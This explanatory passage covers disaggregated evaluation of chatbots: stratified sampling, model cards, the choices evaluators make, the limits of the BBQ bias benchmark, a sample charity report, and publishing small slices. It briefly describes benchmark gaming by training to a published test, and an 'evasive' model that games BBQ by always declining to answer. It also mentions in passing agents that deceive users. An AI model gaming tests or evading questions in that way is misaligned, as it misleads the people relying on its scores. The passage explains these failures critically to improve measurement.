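More data from the small group reduces the need for shrinkage. Suppose a company can pay people to grade 1,000 conversations, and 2% of its users write in Wolof. A simple random sample would contain about 20 Wolof conversations. The company could instead grade 400 in Wolof and 600 in other languages.

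| | Simple random sample | Extra Wolof conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Graded in Wolof | 20 | 400 |
| Margin for Wolof, at 80% | 18 points | 4 points |
| Margin for the overall score, at 80% | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Chance of detecting 76% in Wolof against 84% elsewhere | 13% | 87% |

The overall score becomes slightly less precise, but the company gets a useful score for Wolof. To calculate the overall score, the company has to weight each language's score by its real share of users. If the model scores 60% in Wolof and 80.4% elsewhere, the correct overall score is 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 80.4% = 80%. A plain average of the 1,000 grades would give 72%.

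The company should still choose conversations at random within each language. Kawano and colleagues tested a sample in which answers that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be chosen as other answers. Without an adjustment for this, the estimates were too low, and a larger sample didn't fix them. Samples of complaints or flagged conversations can have the same problem, and the evaluator usually doesn't know the sampling rates needed to correct it. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that a breakdown of a biased sample may be invalid unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about the bias.

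If there aren't 400 conversations to grade, the company can collect them over several months or pay Wolof speakers to use the model, although paid participants may ask for different things than ordinary users. Running the same 20 requests 20 times each would be a poor substitute, because it would measure the model's performance on those requests more precisely without measuring its performance on the other requests Wolof speakers make.

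## What developers publish and what a good report contains

A company that has graded enough conversations in Wolof to score its model in that language still has to decide whether to publish the score. Developers now release a document called a model card or system card with most new models. One of the main reasons for inventing it was to report results broken down by categories such as language or topic.

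### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of what it is for and how well it works. They noted that electronic parts come with datasheets showing how they perform under different conditions, while machine-learning models had no standard equivalent. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration had set another precedent in 1998 by deciding that drug trials must report results by age, race and gender.

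The proposed card has nine sections, of which "Factors" matters most for breaking down results. In it, the developer lists the groups and conditions that could affect performance, then the ones it reports results for, and explains any difference between the two lists. For example, a chatbot's developer might list 40 languages as relevant but report results for only five, explaining that it had no graders for the others, so Wolof speakers could see that the chatbot had not been evaluated in their language.

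Mitchell and colleagues wanted results reported for single factors and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible. They illustrated the need for combinations with a failed 1976 discrimination lawsuit against General Motors. The company had hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers, so the judges saw no discrimination against Black women. But all the secretaries were White, and all the Black factory workers were men.

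One of their two sample cards, for a program that detects smiles in photos, shows a similar effect. The program missed more smiles among men as a whole, but it wrongly reported smiles much more often on older men than on other groups. The other card covers two versions of a program that flags toxic comments. The original version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one performed much more evenly. An old card can therefore be badly wrong about a new release.

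Mitchell and colleagues also recognised that a model card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it. They doubted that standards would soon be strong enough to prevent misleading cards, and recommended outside audits in addition to cards.

### The choices behind a breakdown

Mitchell and colleagues had already used the term "disaggregated evaluation" when Barocas and colleagues set out eleven choices in 2021 that evaluators have to make in this practice. Readers can't reconstruct most of these choices from the scores.

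A good report states whether the evaluation's goal was confirmatory or exploratory. A confirmatory evaluation tests a claim the evaluators stated in advance, such as "the model helps Wolof speakers less than French speakers with benefit claims", and accounts for everything else that could produce the gap. An exploratory evaluation looks for possible gaps to test properly later. Barocas and colleagues consider most of the well-known breakdowns of results exploratory, because confirmatory evaluations are so hard to design.

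Readers may trust outside evaluators more, but outsiders can usually see only a system's answers, while its developer can also examine its parts. If a chatbot does badly in Hindi, its developer can check whether the search engine or the language model is at fault. Outsiders can sometimes separate the effects of the two, as Suzgun and colleagues did when they reran the questions without search.

Evaluators also have to choose a source of data. Existing datasets are cheap but may contain too few people from the group being studied. Women with darker skin made up only 7.4% of one standard set of face photos and 4.4% of another, so *Gender Shades*, a study of face-analysis software, built a new set from photos of members of six national parliaments. Logs of real use record what people ask but often omit which group they belong to. Paid participants can state their own group and give consent,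 but recruiting them costs far more.

Groups can be social categories, such as gender, or observable properties, such as hair length. For a chatbot, the equivalent choice might be between "immigrants" and "people who ask about visas". The visa group is easier to identify, but it includes employers and lawyers and leaves out immigrants who ask about cooking.

Holding other factors constant makes a comparison cleaner but can hide a gap between groups. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that handles glasses worse on women than on men. A test that leaves out everyone with glasses would miss this. A chatbot test that uses only polished English could miss a model that handles spelling mistakes worse in one dialect than in another.

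The choice of metric affects how serious a gap looks. Barocas and colleagues cite a warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that readers stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100%. A fall from 99% to 98% doubles the number of people the system fails, so the institute prefers to report failures.

Finally, evaluators decide who sees the results and the data. The news organisation ProPublica published its data and code when it examined software that predicts reoffending, and other researchers used them to question its conclusions. The *Gender Shades* team gave its photos only to non-commercial researchers. That made misuse less likely, but companies that wanted to test their own products the same way had to build their own version, which could not match the original exactly.

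### When collecting the data does harm

To measure how well a model serves a small group, evaluators have to know who belongs to it. Barocas and colleagues warn that a dataset recording people's group membership can itself harm them, and that some people may not want the evaluation, whatever its benefits. Guessing membership from names or appearance leads to errors and imposes labels that people may reject. Recruiting members of a disadvantaged group avoids guessing but puts more of the work on them.

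If a company trains a classifier to recognise undocumented migrants from their chatbot messages, so that it can check whether they get equally good help, it has also built a tool for finding them. Evaluators can avoid this risk by inventing users or changing a name in the prompt, but those tests show less about how the model treats real people.

Barocas and colleagues point out that a face-recognition system can threaten people whether it works well or badly, so more accurate systems aren't always better for the people they recognise. This objection applies less to a chatbot that explains housing benefit, because the user wants the help.

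### What developers separated in 2026

Publication of model cards has become more regular. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, despite promising at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now lists 16 Gemini cards published or updated in 2026, including one for Gemini 4 Argon dated October.

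The main sections of these documents mostly follow technical skills and types of danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, opens its assessments with biological, cyber and self-improvement risks. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 also puts catastrophic risks and cyberattacks before its section on safeguards, as the contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a short section on health. The table adds three recent documents: Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card (2026). The table's last column gives an example of a difference that the main sections alone would not reveal.

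| Document | What it separates | What that division can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.2 product page | Computer use, robotics, knowledge work, reasoning, reading charts | Good spreadsheets but poor legal letters, both within "knowledge work" |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card | Areas of the usage policy, user wellbeing, bias, integrity | Uneven treatment on a few political topics |
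| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card | Health, mental health, hallucinations, users under 18, several kinds of misbehaviour | Worse health advice in some languages |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 card | Biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities | Any difference in everyday help |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.8 Flash card | Known limitations, mitigations, safety performance | Safe answers that are useful in only some countries |

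The GPT-6 Astra card has about three pages on health and about fifty on alignment and the monitoring of the model's reasoning. Apart from health, no heading in its first nine sections names an everyday use such as tutoring, writing or how-to advice, although practical guidance and writing make up about half of ChatGPT messages.

Users under 18 are the only group of people with a heading in those nine sections, and that heading is about safe answers. OpenAI reports that Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently than its predecessor did. A test of those limits would not detect whether a 15-year-old gets worse help with maths than an adult.

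This emphasis is reasonable, because an agent that deceives its users or helps to build a weapon could do far more harm than one that writes a poor letter, and regulators need evidence about those risks. But an advice charity choosing between two chatbots needs to know how well each one handles benefit claims and Portuguese, and the main headings are of little use for that.

Even within one kind of work, the ranking of models can depend on the metric. Anthropic's product page reports two results for five models on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work. Fable 5.2 ranks first by rubric, with 66.1%, but second by Elo rating, which comes from head-to-head comparisons. It has 1,785 Elo points, while the model in first place has 1,800 and ranks fourth by rubric. A developer that published only one of these results could truthfully present either model as the best.

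The same page reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, with no margin of error beside it. The margin would be about 6 points if the score came from 240 projects and about 2 points if it came from 2,400. Readers need the count or the margin next to the score, because a reference to a separate methodology section is easy to ignore.

Developers also revise these documents. Two days after releasing its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the model name on figures in three sections. OpenAI expanded the limitations in its GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication, adding that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Both companies logged the changes, so anyone quoting a score can check whether it has since changed.

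### Why a near-perfect BBQ score says little about help

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is a widely used test of social bias. A team at New York University released it in 2021. It has about 58,000 multiple-choice questions on nine kinds of bias, including bias based on age, disability or religion.

The questions come in ambiguous and unambiguous versions. An ambiguous version might describe a pensioner and a student waiting at a library help desk, then ask who can't use the printer. The right answer is that there isn't enough information, and a model that picks the pensioner may be relying on a stereotype. The unambiguous version adds that the student has never used a printer, so the right answer is the student.

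Evaluators report accuracy for each version, along with a bias score. On ambiguous questions, the bias score works out as:

bias score = (answers that match the stereotype − answers that reverse it) / all ambiguous questions

OpenAI's net stereotype rate for names uses the same subtraction. Three imaginary models show why the bias score should be reported with both accuracy figures. Each model answers 1,000 questions of each kind.

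| Model | Ambiguous questions right | Match the stereotype | Reverse it | Bias score | Unambiguous questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 980 | 18 | 2 | 1.6% | 950 |
| Guessing | 700 | 156 | 144 | 1.2% | 950 |
| Evasive | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The guessing model has a lower bias score than the careful one, although it makes 15 times as many unfounded guesses. The evasive model always answers that there isn't enough information, so it looks perfect on ambiguous questions but is useless on the others. Pooling the two kinds of question can also hide harm. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* found harm that appeared only in ambiguous contexts.

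A model that scores 99% on both kinds of BBQ question may still help people unequally. BBQ tests what a model concludes about people in a short story, and its questions don't change with the user, so it can't detect a shorter answer for Ashley than for Anthony, or a refusal to tell Alexei when ovulation occurs. The questions also reflect stereotypes common in the United States, and developers may have trained on them, since they have been public for years. A high BBQ score mainly shows that a model avoids one well-known kind of mistake, though a low score is a reason to worry.

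### A sample report

Suppose an advice charity tests a chatbot on 1,300 randomly chosen conversations, each from a different user. Trained advisers grade every conversation as helpful or unhelpful. An LLM judge also grades them, because the charity wants to use the judge for monthly checks. Before the test, the charity decides to compare the other topics with how-to advice, its most common topic.

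| Topic | Conversations | Helpful | 95% interval | Gap from how-to advice | Judge's score | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How-to advice | 400 | 88% | 84–91% | – | 89% | 60% |
| Letters and forms | 400 | 84% | 80–87% | 4 ± 5 points | 86% | 25% |
| Tax | 400 | 78% | 74–82% | 10 ± 5 points | 83% | 12% |
| Immigration | 100 | 62% | 52–71% | 26 ± 10 points | 78% | 3% |

The number of conversations shows how much evidence there is. Immigration has only 100, so its interval is more than twice as wide as the others. These are Wilson intervals, which also work for small slices.

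Both scores are uncertain, so the gap between them has its own margin of error. The 4-point gap for letters could be due to chance. The gaps for tax and immigration remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three comparisons, but they don't show why the chatbot does worse. If experienced advisers scored 65% on the same immigration questions with the same graders, the questions would probably be hard for everyone, and the chatbot would be close to the usual standard. If the advisers scored 90%, the charity should send users with immigration questions to a person.

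The judge's score shows whether the monthly checks would be reliable. The judge scores how-to advice one point too high and immigration 16 points too high, which would shrink the measured gap between them from 26 points to 11. Even a correct overall score could include mistakes that cancel out, so the charity should also publish how often the judge passes helpful and unhelpful answers. In this example, it passes 58 of the 62 helpful immigration answers and 20 of the 38 unhelpful ones.

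The share of real use provides the weights for an overall score:

0.60 × 88% + 0.25 × 84% + 0.12 × 78% + 0.03 × 62% = 85%

A plain average of the four topics would give 78%, and a plain average of the 1,300 grades would give 82%. All three figures are correct, so the charity has to say which one it is using. The weights can also be used to estimate how many people get unhelpful advice. If the chatbot has 50,000 conversations a month, about 3,600 people get unhelpful how-to advice and about 570 get unhelpful immigration advice. Improving how-to advice could help more people, but the chatbot serves people with immigration questions worst, and they may have the most to lose.

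Below the table, the charity should give the model's version, its system prompt, the dates of the conversations and the grading instructions. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer a template for such notes in *SPHERE*, with five questions: what is being evaluated, how, by whom, over what period, and how the evaluators checked their method. They developed it for systems in which people work with AI, and used it to review 39 of them.

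Their example card describes a test of AngleKindling, a tool that suggests story angles to journalists. Twelve professional journalists tried it in sessions of up to an hour, and the evaluators varied whether participants used it before or after a rival tool. A reader can quickly see that the evidence is about experts and short-term use. For the charity, the same template would show whether the advisers graded the language model alone or the whole service, including its search engine. It would also show whether two advisers would have given the same grades.

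None of the five questions on a SPHERE card requires scores by topic or user group, so a developer could complete the card carefully and still publish only an average. The card works best alongside a table like the charity's.

### Whether to publish every slice

Developers can object that a published weakness becomes a target for training. If a model is known to score 62% on immigration, its developer may train it on questions just like those in the test. The improvement is real if the model gets better at immigration questions in general. If its score rises to 85% on the old questions but only 64% on new ones, most of the gain is specific to the test.

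A developer can publish the scores, keep the questions private and write new ones for each release. Outsiders then can't repeat the test themselves, as they could with ProPublica's, but an independent evaluator could hold the questions and run it for them. Publishing only an average doesn't prevent gaming either. The charity's chatbot could gain 2 points on how-to advice and lose 20 on immigration, and its overall score would still rise by 0.6 points.

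Privacy is a stronger objection for small groups. If a company reports that 5 of the 12 villagers who used its chatbot asked about debt, and that 4 of the 11 women did, anyone who knows the only man among them learns that he asked about debt. Leaving out small slices helps only if readers can't work them out from the other figures. If the charity left immigration out of its table but reported 1,062 helpful answers in 1,300 conversations in total, a reader could subtract the other three topics and get 62 out of 100.

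Mitchell and colleagues mention differential privacy as a protection, which adds random noise so that no published figure depends noticeably on any one person. With a common setting, the noise in a count is typically about 1.4 conversations. This would widen the margin of error from about 16 points to 19 for a slice of 25 conversations with a score of 80%, and would make almost no difference for a slice of 400. The noise therefore adds little to the uncertainty that small slices already have, although the company has to add more noise if it publishes many figures about the same people.

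A long table will probably contain a few false alarms, and a journalist might write a story about one. The developer can mark the comparisons it planned in advance and label the rest as exploratory, a distinction that Barocas and colleagues draw.

Publishing only selected results misleads readers more than publishing a long table. Suppose a model's true score is 80% on each of 20 topics, and the developer tests it on 100 conversations per topic. If the developer published only the five highest scores, they would average about 85% by chance, even though each was genuine. Readers can detect this only if the developer lists every slice it measured, including those too small to score. A one-line entry such as "Wolof: 12 conversations, too few to report" also shows Wolof speakers that the model's overall score may not apply to them.
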